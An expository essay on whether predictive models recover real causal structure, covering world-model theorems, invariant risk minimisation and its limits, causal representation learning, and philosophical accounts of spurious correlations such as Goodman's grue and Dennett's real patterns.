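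Counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case if the agent had acted differently, also need further assumptions. Suppose that each of two drugs cures half of all patients. An agent may know both rates exactly but not know whether the drugs cure the same patients, so it can't tell whether a patient who didn't recover on the first drug would have recovered on the second. Nayebi proved that this holds in general, even when the agent's choices reveal the effect of every action exactly.

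### The argument from convergence

Another argument for real structure compares networks with one another. Datasets contain different accidental patterns but come from the same world, so if networks with different designs and kinds of training data develop similar internal representations, the world is the obvious thing they have in common. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that general pressures on learning push models towards a shared statistical model of reality. Nayebi cites evidence that representations become more alike as tasks become more general. The similarity extends across designs and kinds of data, and to activity in brain areas for vision, hearing, movement, memory and language.

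Nayebi also proved a version of the claim. If two agents have almost no regret on the same family of tests, and neither keeps distinctions that the tests don't require, their memories must sort past experience in the same way, up to relabelling. The result may not apply to large networks, which have room for many distinctions they don't need.

Networks can also agree because they share a shortcut. When networks were trained on images that each joined a digit to a photograph, all of them relied on the digit. They had the same dataset and the same bias towards simple features. Large collections of text and pictures also share accidental correlations, such as the association between nurses and women. Convergence is therefore good evidence of real structure only where the networks' data do not share an accidental correlation that could explain it.

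Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found that language models can agree with people without relying on an abstract model. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems about everyday situations. People got 71% right, and the models tended to fail on the same problems. For example, when a problem described someone turning around, both did worse if a painting was to the person's north than if a city was, although turning around changes neither direction. When the researchers disturbed neurons inside the models, they found that the match with people depended mainly on neurons that responded to a problem's content rather than its structure. The study compared answers, not representations, so it bears on the hypothesis only indirectly. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87% but matched people less closely, which suggests that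 some of the agreement consisted of shared errors.

### New problems in physics

Unpublished problems are a more direct test of whether a model can handle new cases. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 calculations from current research in theoretical physics, each typically taking a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with software tools and web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it got 46. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences between scores mean little.

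One problem requires the solver to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Astra did this, but two weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Their error resembles a shortcut, since the formulas appear with this kind of problem in the literature but fail when a condition changes. Removing web access had little effect, and Chandra and colleagues infer from this that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But the literature did not contain the answers, which were numbers that are hard to guess. To get them, an agent had to pick out the relevant formulas and adapt them correctly to a new case. It is hard to see how a model could do this so reliably if it knew only which expressions tend to occur together.

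These problems hardly test the separate task of finding the structure. Each question names the physical system and gives values for its quantities. The agent has to ignore some irrelevant quantities, but it chooses from a short list within a theory that physicists have already worked out. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems and note that building theories and choosing questions come before calculation in research.

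The only problem that no agent solved required working in the opposite direction, from a curve to the differential equation behind it. This is closer to discovering a law from data, which researchers have tested with a transformer trained on planetary orbits. This failure is weak evidence of a general inability, because it involves only one problem, whose intended solution departed somewhat from the wording of the question.

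In *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models scored between 49% and 68% on 63 problems that asked them to derive a published result. On 43 problems that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what followed, they scored between 19% and 74% without outside materials. Success with known derivations is thus a poor guide to how well a model will perform when the assumptions change.

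### The competence that the theorems assume

The main objection to the theorems is that they assume the broad competence that critics dispute. Critics who think a model relies on shortcuts expect it to fail when conditions change, and the theorems guarantee nothing about a model that fails. Both sides can accept the mathematics and still disagree about whether a model has learned causal structure. Defenders infer from its robustness that it has, but critics who believe it hasn't infer that it will fail in some way testers have yet to find.

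Lu, Wu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* (2026) that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. The proof doesn't cover agents that also use their history. More generally, though, success at a web task often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in, and an agent can succeed even if its model of everything else is completely wrong.

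Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on that transition, its choices reveal the transition's probability to within about 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, even if the agent does badly on other goals. Their procedure checks the estimate against the true probability, so it works only where somebody already knows that probability. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly proved that agents that can reliably carry out a set of intended actions, such as picking up a block, must have a predictive model of what those actions do, though this model may cover only a small part of the world.

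A narrow skill requires little knowledge. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), the information that an optimal policy for a single goal contains about its environment equals the number of states times the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full table of transitions has up to 1,900 independent probabilities.

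Nayebi's theorem assumes competence only on average, but the average is still taken over a particular set of tests. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Suppose a classifier could name every bird correctly from its shape but follows the background instead. If 95% of the birds it meets are in their usual surroundings, it loses only 5 percentage points of accuracy on average, and a requirement of low average regret might not rule it out. The loss becomes large only when the backgrounds are changed, so whether the classifier has to learn to tell the bird from its background depends on how often the tests include such changes.

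## The view that structure needs varied data and added assumptions

Researchers in causal learning apply the same point to training data. If a classifier has to tell the bird from its background only when its tests vary the background, it will probably learn to do so only when its training examples vary the background too. They also argue that variation is never enough by itself, because a learner still needs assumptions to choose between explanations that fit the same data. On this view, a model may well recover real structure, but anyone who thinks it has should be able to name the variation and assumptions that made this possible.

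### Two causal accounts of the same data

Suppose two measurements, X and Y, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If X causes Y, X could arise at random and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and has variance 0.36. If Y causes X, Y could arise at random and X = 0.8Y + noise, where the noise is independent of Y and has the same variance. If everything is Gaussian (follows the bell curve), both accounts give exactly the same joint distribution, which makes them observationally equivalent. A model that predicts one measurement from the other does equally well under either account. Only an intervention can distinguish them. When an experimenter sets X to 2, Y will average 1.6 if X causes Y, and 0 if Y causes X.

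Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that collecting more data of the same kind gives a better estimate of the distribution but cannot separate causal accounts that imply the same distribution. In Ni's example, raising X by one unit raises Y by b, and raising Y by one unit raises W by c, so the effect of X on W is bc. With Gaussian noise, the same data also fit a graph in which Y causes both X and W, and another in which W causes Y and Y causes X. In both, changing X has no effect on W. Even with unlimited observations, an analyst therefore cannot tell whether the effect of X on W is bc or zero.

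An added assumption can show which of two correlated variables is the cause. Suppose X is a coin toss scored +1 or −1, and Y is X plus a second, independent toss scored the same way, so Y is −2, 0 or 2. The best linear prediction of Y from X is X itself, and its error is the second toss, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is −2 or 2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0, so the size of the error depends on Y. An analyst who assumes that an effect is a multiple of its cause plus independent noise can therefore rule out Y as the cause. If X and the noise were Gaussian, the error would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and this test could not identify the cause. Shimizu and colleagues built a well-known method, LiNGAM, on this asymmetry in 2006.

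Ni describes other assumptions with the same effect. A nonlinear relation with additive noise usually fits in only one direction. If all the noises have the same variance, the measurement with the smaller variance is the cause, even when everything is Gaussian. But whether the noises have the same variance depends on the units, because recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million without changing what causes what.

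### What stays the same when the data vary

Data from several environments are another source of help. Arjovsky and colleagues show how with three quantities:

X₁ = noise of variance s

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The noises are independent, and s differs between environments. X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. The task is to predict Y by linear regression, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error. Regression on both X₁ and X₂ gives X₁ a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1). X₁ differs from Y by an error of variance s, while X₂ differs from Y by an error of variance 1, and the best combination weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance.

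| s | Weight on X₁ alone | Weight on X₂ alone | Weights on X₁ and X₂ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 and 0.91 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in every environment. Someone who did not know the causal graph could find the cause of Y by running the regressions in each environment and finding the one whose weights stay the same.

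This stability can greatly reduce accuracy. At s = 10, the mean squared error is 0.91 with both quantities and 10 with X₁ alone. The combined predictor fitted at s = 10 is still more accurate at s = 1, with an error of 0.83 against 1. It becomes less accurate only after a larger change, such as to s = 0.1, where its error is still 0.83 and that of X₁ alone is 0.1. If something fixes X₂ at 100, the combined predictor gives a value near 91 for Y, although Y still averages 0. Whether the invariant predictor is the better choice depends on how likely such changes are.

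Pooling the environments before training does not produce the invariant predictor, because X₂ predicts well in the pooled data too. Training on the worst environment's error doesn't produce it either. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the environments' errors, so it also favours X₂. They object to shuffling data for the same reason. The people who assembled MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers evenly across the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike but discarded the evidence of which features vary from writer to writer.

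In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, a systematic version of the comparison. It tests every subset of the measured variables, keeps those whose relation to Y is the same in all environments, and reports the variables that all of these subsets share. Patel (2026) showed in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, when the environments vary enough and none of them changes how Y responds to its causes, the subsets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. A passing subset can still include unnecessary variables, such as a cause of X₁, so the direct causes are the smallest subset that passes.

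Patel separates two requirements that are often lumped together as "sufficiently diverse" environments but can fail independently. Some environments must disturb the route from Y to each of its effects, or an effect will pass as stable. Some must also disturb each direct cause, or a subset that leaves one out may pass. Suppose the environments in the regression example changed only the spread of X₁ and left both noises alone. Regressing Y on X₁ and X₂ together would then give the same weights in every environment, and X₂ would pass no matter how many environments of that kind were added.

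Patel also found that the statistical test is a weak point. Two natural designs for it wrongly rejected invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Patel's final choice did better but still rejected too many of them.

### Learning features instead of choosing variables

Testing subsets is hopeless for photographs. The number of subsets doubles with every pixel, and no single pixel makes a bird a waterbird. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation, in which a network learns features whose relation to the label is stable:

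minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, in every environment e

Φ turns an input into features, w turns the features into a prediction, and Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The sum is ordinary training error. The constraint requires a single w to be the best one in each environment. If the features are X₁ and X₂, this is impossible, because the best weights differ between environments. If X₁ is the only feature, a weight of 1 is best everywhere. The error term is needed because a feature that is always zero also satisfies the constraint. With only one environment, the constraint rules nothing out and the method reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

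The constraint contains a separate minimisation for every environment, which makes it very hard to apply to a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ produces the prediction, and w is a number that rescales it. The derivative measures how fast the error in environment e changes when w changes slightly. When the derivative is zero in every environment, no small rescaling would reduce the error in any of them. The number λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for stability.

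In the regression example, the combined predictor that is best at s = 10 has no penalty in that environment, but its squared derivative is about 2.7 at s = 20. X₁ alone has no penalty in either environment. These two environments are enough to single out X₁, because the only pairs of weights with no penalty in both are (1, 0), which is X₁ alone, and (0, 0), which the error term rules out.

The method also worked on the coloured digits, whose colour is misleading in the test environment. A network trained with IRMv1 scored 66.9% there, compared with 17.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 75% for an ideal rule based on the digit's shape. In training, the IRMv1 network scored 70.8%, well below the ordinarily trained network, which followed the colour.

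Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, when features are a linear function of the input, invariance across enough training environments guarantees invariance across all environments. The number of environments required grows with the number of input dimensions. They reported trying and failing to prove a similar result for nonlinear features, the kind that neural networks learn.

### How the penalty can fail

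Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain why the nonlinear result could not be obtained. In their model, every example has some invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and d environmental features, whose relation to the label differs between environments. They assume unlimited data from each of E training environments, which removes sampling error. If the input is a linear function of all these features, the best solution under the constraint uses only the invariant features when E is greater than d. When E is d or less, and the environments are not redundant, the best solution also uses environmental features, which lower its training error.

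This is because unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose a bird photograph has two environmental features, the blueness of its lower half and the brightness of its upper half, scored so that landbirds have the opposite averages to waterbirds. Waterbirds average 2 on blueness and 1 on brightness in one environment, and 1 and 2 in another. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint if its spread is also the same in both. A third environment in which waterbirds average −1 on both features would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average −2 there. If that environment appears only after training, a model that relies on the sum will misclassify most of the birds in it.

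Each new environment can rule out one such combination, but photographs may differ in thousands of ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the case where E exceeds d as "perhaps unlikely". They also proved that with too few environments and strong enough background cues, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can satisfy the constraint and outperform the invariant predictor in training.

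For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that first checks whether an input resembles the training environments. If it does, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Otherwise it uses all of them, as an ordinary classifier would. Hardly any training examples fall into that second group, so the penalty is close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly every example falls into it. If the environmental features are also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong almost every time. The proof establishes only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it, but it does mean that a small penalty in training is poor evidence of invariance elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered all the possibilities, ordinary training could be expected to do just as well.

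Large networks can also defeat the penalty more simply, by memorising every training example. The loss is then close to zero in each environment, and so is the derivative, so the penalty has no effect even if the network uses the background for every new picture.

Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can miss an invariance that the original objective would capture, even in small problems very close to the examples that motivated the method. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The method is also extremely sensitive to which examples happen to be in the sample.

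### Replies to the criticism

Defenders of the approach replied that it suits some problems and not others. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared how much data each method needs and concluded that the better choice depends on how the data arise. Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier argued that when people label pictures by looking at them, the picture determines the label in much the same way everywhere, so ordinary training has a good chance of learning this relation if the data are plentiful. Searching for invariance should help more when some inputs are effects of the label, as X₂ is an effect of Y, because these relations can change from place to place.

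Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, has since conceded in *Against All Likelihood* that there was only limited evidence that the method beats ordinary training, and benchmark comparisons often failed to reproduce an advantage. He blames difficult optimisation and labels that each carry only a few bits of information about the mechanism behind them. He still defends the principle and thinks that language models, whose outputs are long and richly structured, could make it easier to test for invariance.

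His example is a corpus that endlessly repeats that Berlin is the capital of France. A model trained to predict this text will learn the falsehood, which is the correct result under its training objective. A person would check whether newspapers, encyclopedias, teachers and friends agree, and would dismiss a statement that one source repeats and all the others contradict, largely regardless of how often it was repeated. This is a good description of how people use independent sources, but agreement is less informative when the sources depend on one another, since a mistake copied by every encyclopedia would also be invariant.

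Even where the invariant structure is the only one that fits, finding it may take too long. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which one hidden direction in the data predicts the label in the same way in every environment. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a manageable number of examples, but it takes exponential time. The paper proves that no fast method can find the direction from that many examples if a certain kind of sparse search problem is as hard as it appears to be. The result concerns worst cases and rests on an unproven assumption, so it gives little reason to expect failure on ordinary photographs. It does show that identifiability alone does not guarantee that a learner succeeds.

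Zhou and colleagues also studied how much the environments have to differ. In one simplified setting, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

1/(E · γ²)

where E is the number of environments and γ measures how differently they shift the spurious features. Spreading the same total number of examples over more environments therefore gains nothing unless the new environments are more different. If they differ half as much, the learner needs four times as many examples. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. The formula assumes that the environments disturb every spurious direction, so a large difference in one feature cannot make up for a lack of variation in another.

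### When the variables themselves are unknown

In the regression example, X₁ and X₂ had already been measured. A photograph records only pixels, not the variables that matter, such as the kind of bird, its position and the light. Causal representation learning tries to recover both these hidden variables and the causal graph that connects them. The usual model is x = g(z), where z is the hidden variables, x is the measurements, and g is an unknown mixing function that turns z into x.

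Without further assumptions, the hidden variables cannot be recovered from the data, even in the easiest case, where they are independent and there is no causal graph to find. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a 1999 paper by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Suppose, for example, that a picture depends on two independent quantities, the position of a lamp and its brightness. If we stretch the scale of each so that both follow the same bell curve, and plot one against the other, the cloud of points is round and looks the same when turned by 45 degrees. The turned axes give two new quantities that are also independent, but each is a blend of position and brightness. A second mixing function can undo the turn and then apply the first, so the blended quantities generate exactly the same pictures. Every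 other angle gives another solution.

No amount of data of this kind can favour position and brightness over the blends. A network might still learn position and brightness if its inductive bias happens to favour them, but its accuracy in modelling the pictures would not be evidence that it had.

Interventions can exclude the blends, because an experimenter who moves the lamp changes its position and leaves its brightness alone. How much interventions reveal depends on their kind. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how the variable responds to them. RNA interference, for example, usually reduces a gene's activity without disconnecting it from the genes that regulate it. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) reviews what earlier researchers proved about interventions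 on single variables. The table applies these results to ten hidden variables, and its bottom row gives a result for environments in which several variables may change at once.

| Mixing function | Data | For 10 variables | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One hard intervention on each variable | 10 interventions | Every variable, up to order and scale, and the whole causal graph |
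| Linear | One soft intervention on each variable | 10 interventions | Which variables are upstream of which, with each variable blended with those upstream of it |
| Nonlinear | Two different hard interventions on each variable, plus data without any | 20 interventions and 1 undisturbed dataset | The variables and their graph |
| Nonlinear | 2n + edges + 1 environments with unknown changes | 36 environments, if there are 15 edges | Which variables are linked, without directions, with some variables blended with neighbours |

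In the formula 2n + edges + 1, n is the number of hidden variables. The edges belong to an undirected graph that links each variable to its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Ten variables and 15 edges would therefore require 20 + 15 + 1 = 36 environments, so the twenty wildlife cameras of Beery and colleagues would be too few. The environments must also differ in sufficiently independent ways, so 36 near-copies would not be enough.

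Ng and colleagues also recovered the directions of the arrows. They assume that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. If a variable has no effects, the logarithm of the probability density is then a parabola in that variable, with the same curvature whatever values the others take. If it has effects, the curvature generally changes from point to point, because the density also depends on how well the variable's value fits theirs. The proof uses this difference to find a variable without effects, takes its neighbours in the undirected graph as its causes, removes it, and repeats this on the rest. This requires the 36 environments plus at least one more for every variable that has effects. A recovered variable may also remain blended with one of its direct causes, if that cause directly affects everything the variable affects.

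### Which assumptions the data can support

All these theorems have the form "if the assumptions hold, then only this structure fits". Their practical value depends on whether anyone can tell that the assumptions hold, which is much easier for some assumptions than for others.

The variety of the environments is relatively easy to measure. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and subtracting the smallest from the largest. For the coloured digits, the colour's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, a gap of 0.2, while the shape's is 0.5 in both. They recommend estimating this variety before blaming an algorithm for failing to find an invariance. However, the measure works only for features that somebody has already measured or a network has already learned, and it cannot reveal a background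 cue that never varied.

An analyst can also test some assumptions about noise. If an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise, the prediction errors on new data should be independent of the cause. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a hidden common cause or a small sample can produce a false pass.

The division into environments is harder to justify. Most datasets do not record one. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while splitting on an arbitrary variable may create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, build the environments themselves. They assemble sets of reasoning problems with the same logical structure, because ordinary collections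 are not sorted this way. This works when the designer already knows which structure should stay the same.

Another common requirement is knowing what each intervention changed. Some theorems require only that the analyst know which environments disturbed the same hidden variable, but Ng and colleagues proved that, with interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing the targets, apart from their names. A biologist who chooses which gene to silence may have this information, but someone who collects photographs from the web does not.

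Other assumptions are almost impossible to test with data. Most of the theorems require that the measurements completely determine the hidden variables, which fails when, for example, a bird is partly behind a reed. Many also require the analyst to know how many hidden variables there are. Every method that relies on invariance assumes that the stable relation will stay stable in unseen environments, which data from past environments can refute but not establish.

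Much of the work from 2026 tries to rely on weaker assumptions. Chen and colleagues still assume linear mixing, but they allow several variables to change at once and the noise to differ between environments, as it would if laboratories used different instruments. They still need at least as many environments as hidden variables, and at most one noise term may be Gaussian. They tried the method on the internal states of language models. Earlier researchers had found signs that concepts correspond to directions in these states, which would make linear mixing a reasonable approximation.

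*TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) drops the assumption that a system switches abruptly from one mechanism to another. A person who speeds up from a walk to a run, for example, passes through states in between. The method learns each pure mechanism from labelled examples, then describes intermediate moments as weighted mixtures of the pure mechanisms. On synthetic and real data, the recovered weights had correlations of up to 0.99 with the true ones. Fan and colleagues point out that every quantity in their error bounds can be estimated from data, which is unusual in the field, although one quantity requires examples of mixed states. The bounds hold only if the observations determine the hidden variables and the intermediate states really are mixtures of the pure ones.

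Most identifiability theorems also assume unlimited data. Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026), in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*, address estimation from limited, noisy samples. In simulations, some based on a real protein network, their method recovered hidden variables more accurately than other methods. To do so, they had to assume more in other respects, namely that the mixing is linear and that the analyst knows both the causal graph and the target of every intervention.

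Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, connect this theory to the way engineers usually train networks. They write both as the same kind of objective:

task loss + λ · constraint on the hidden variables

Work on ordinary training has concentrated on choosing the task, such as reconstructing a picture, filling in a missing part, or recognising two altered copies of the same picture. Causal researchers have concentrated on the constraint, for example that the hidden variables should have few causal links. On the CausalVerse benchmark, Li and colleagues found that how much a causal constraint helped depended strongly on the task it was paired with. A theorem about the constraint is therefore a poor guide to how well a whole method will work.

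The results are consistent with the view that capable models recover real structure. An ordinary network's inductive bias acts as an added assumption and may suit the world well. Text from many sources also varies in far more ways than two sets of coloured digits. But the impossibility result shows that accurate prediction on one kind of data is not enough to infer that a model has found the right hidden variables. Drawing that conclusion about a particular model requires evidence from changed conditions or from interventions on the model itself.

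Lopez-Paz treats invariance as a test of objectivity as well as a training method. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, he considers a fact objective if it stays the same under all "admissible" transformations. Physicists reason similarly about speed. A passenger's speed differs for observers on the train and on the platform, and no mechanical experiment favours either observer, so physicists do not count absolute speed as physically real. They do count the speed of one object relative to another, which is the same for both observers. By this standard, a learner that relied only on invariant features would be relying on what is objective.

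In physics, well-tested theories indicate which transformations are admissible, but Lopez-Paz acknowledges that machine learning has no general method for choosing them. Nozick thought that scientists revise their lists of admissible transformations and objective facts together as they learn more. For bird photographs, the people who assemble the environments have to decide beforehand that a new kind of bird should change the label and a new background should not.

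## The view that "spurious" depends on the purpose

If people have to decide in advance which changes should not affect the label, that decision may be what makes a correlation spurious. Under the textbook definition in statistics, however, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, whatever its intended use. An engineer cannot tell from that definition which correlations a model should use. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation between the two is spurious in the textbook sense. But it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the night's brightness might do fairly well.

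### Four reasons for calling a correlation spurious

Bell and Wang studied what machine-learning researchers mean by "spurious". They searched Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers. From a random sample of 200 they kept the 49 relevant ones, added 16 that other papers often cite, and read these 65 closely to work out categories. They then applied the categories to the remaining papers, which brought the total to 287.

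Only 12 of the 287 papers used a causal definition. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would not hold in new data (126 papers), was irrelevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was not one a person would use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons, which Bell and Wang call "pragmatic frames" and name generalisability, relevance, harmfulness and human-likeness.

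The frames can lead to different judgments of the same model, such as the pneumonia classifier that picked up on a metal token in the X-ray. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and tests how well such networks work at new sites, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Suppose that 30% of the patients X-rayed at hospital A have pneumonia, but only 2% of those at hospital B, and that a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. A patient with the shadow then has a 68% chance of pneumonia at A and a 9% chance at B. If the model is meant to estimate risk at these two hospitals, it should use the token, because the token reveals which hospital took the X-ray.

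| Frame | The token is acceptable if | The token is spurious if |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | new patients come from the same hospitals | new patients come from other hospitals |
| Relevance | the task is to estimate a patient's risk | the task is to find signs of disease in the lungs |
| Harmfulness | managers use the estimates only to plan how many beds each hospital needs | doctors use them to decide whom to treat first, so that sick patients at B have to wait |
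| Human-likeness | the standard is a doctor who knows the local infection rates | the standard is a radiologist describing the image |

Each frame therefore requires a further choice, and Bell and Wang find that researchers often leave this choice unstated. Researchers who appeal to generalisability have to specify which populations matter, because any correlation fails in some possible population. Relevance depends on the available labels. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a picture of a man holding a fish called a tench. The picture is labelled "tench", and the collection has no label for "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant.

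Using human-likeness as the standard requires a settled account of how people see, but some findings about visual perception differ between societies. It also conflicts with the aim of building systems that outperform people. Relying on a correlation can cause harm even when the correlation is real and stable. For example, abusive comments online mention minority groups unusually often, but a filter that relied on this would block innocent comments that mention those groups.

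### Green and grue

Researchers' disagreement about a word doesn't prove that the world contains no distinction for it to mark. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is a more serious challenge, because it applies to any learner with a limited set of observations. Choose a future date, say 1 January 2040. Call an object "grue" if somebody examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. The argument has four steps:

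1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green.
2. All these examinations took place before 2040, so every one of these emeralds is also grue.
3. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well.
4. For an emerald that nobody examines until after the date, "all emeralds are green" predicts green and "all emeralds are grue" predicts blue.

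Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not make the word artificial. Suppose we call an object "bleen" if somebody examines it before 2040 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2040, and otherwise bleen". Neither the observations nor the logical form of the definitions favours our vocabulary.

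Goodman's solution was that people project "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment therefore depends on how speakers have used a word rather than on any property of emeralds. The article *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this solution is inadequate too. One difficulty is explaining why a new scientific term, which has no record of use, can deserve more trust than an old one.

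A neural network's rule can also be grue-like. The predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe, for example, starts using unstable features once inputs stop resembling its training data. If networks seldom learn such rules, the reason must be their inductive bias, which plays the role that entrenchment plays in Goodman's account. Engineers influence that bias when they choose an architecture and training method, so their past decisions help determine which regularities a network projects.

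Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that neural networks give philosophers a reason to reopen Goodman's riddle. Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes, often too slight for people to notice, that cause a network to give a wrong answer. Networks may make these errors because they use features that predict the label but mean nothing to us. Buckner asks which of these features are real properties that only an "alien" form of perception can detect, and which are artefacts of deep learning. An artefact can still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is good evidence of a bright light nearby, although the flare comes from the camera. Predictive success alone therefore cannot show that a feature belongs to the object in the picture.

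### Patterns that pay

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that depends less on the history of a language. In his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. He considers a grid of 900 dots, in which each row of ninety alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones. Listing the colours one by one takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, it takes a few bits to state the rule and only about 73 more to list the exceptions in an efficient code. With 25% wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With 50% wrong, they take all 900, and the rule no longer helps.

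Compressing old data can't show whether green or grue is the real pattern, because both words describe the emeralds equally well before 2040. Any difference in description length comes from the definitions, and so from the language one starts with. Dennett's other test is whether a person could get rich by betting on the pattern in new cases. Someone who bet on grue would start losing in 2040, but until then would win as often as someone who bet on green. The test therefore explains what makes a pattern real but can't identify real patterns in advance.

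The betting test also allows the choice of pattern to depend on purpose. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on a simple pattern with many exceptions, while Brown has found further order in what Jones treats as noise and makes errors only 5% of the time. Brown's predictions take more work, so Jones can place more bets. Both may get rich, in which case both patterns are real. Which is preferable depends on how much errors cost and how much work the gambler can put in. Dennett accepts that two observers could permanently disagree about which parts of the data are pattern and which are noise, with no deeper fact to settle the matter. But he doesn't accept that every apparent pattern is real, since nobody has got rich by betting on the intricate patterns astrologers see in events.

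By this standard, many spurious correlations are real patterns. If the background matches the label in 95% of pictures, knowing the background reduces the average information needed to record each label from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. A gambler could make money by betting that a bird pictured by a lake is a waterbird, as long as photographers kept taking pictures of the same kinds of birds in the same settings. Dennett's test therefore excludes chance correlations, which don't hold in new data, but not stable ones like the correlation that the Waterbirds dataset imitates.

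McAllister raises a related problem for the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that the world contains relatively few phenomena. Data contain many patterns, and McAllister argues that Bogen and Woodward gave no coherent way for a scientist to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter criterion than Dennett's, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If a pattern is well instantiated, a short program can compute a faithful interpretation. This should count against contrived interpretations, although program length depends partly on the programming language.

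### Do a network's predictions have an ontology?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether we can learn anything about what exists from a network that predicts well. Hooker and Hooker (2018), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, argue that machine learning produces "naked predictions", numbers with no interpretation in terms of what exists. They imagine that Newton had a learning machine instead of his theory and looked inside it for the law of gravity. He would probably have found hundreds of pages of numerical relations that the machine could use but he could not. They leave open whether a Martian who was comfortable with those pages would have an interpretable model. If the answer depends on the reader, then whether the network lacks an ontology also depends on the reader.

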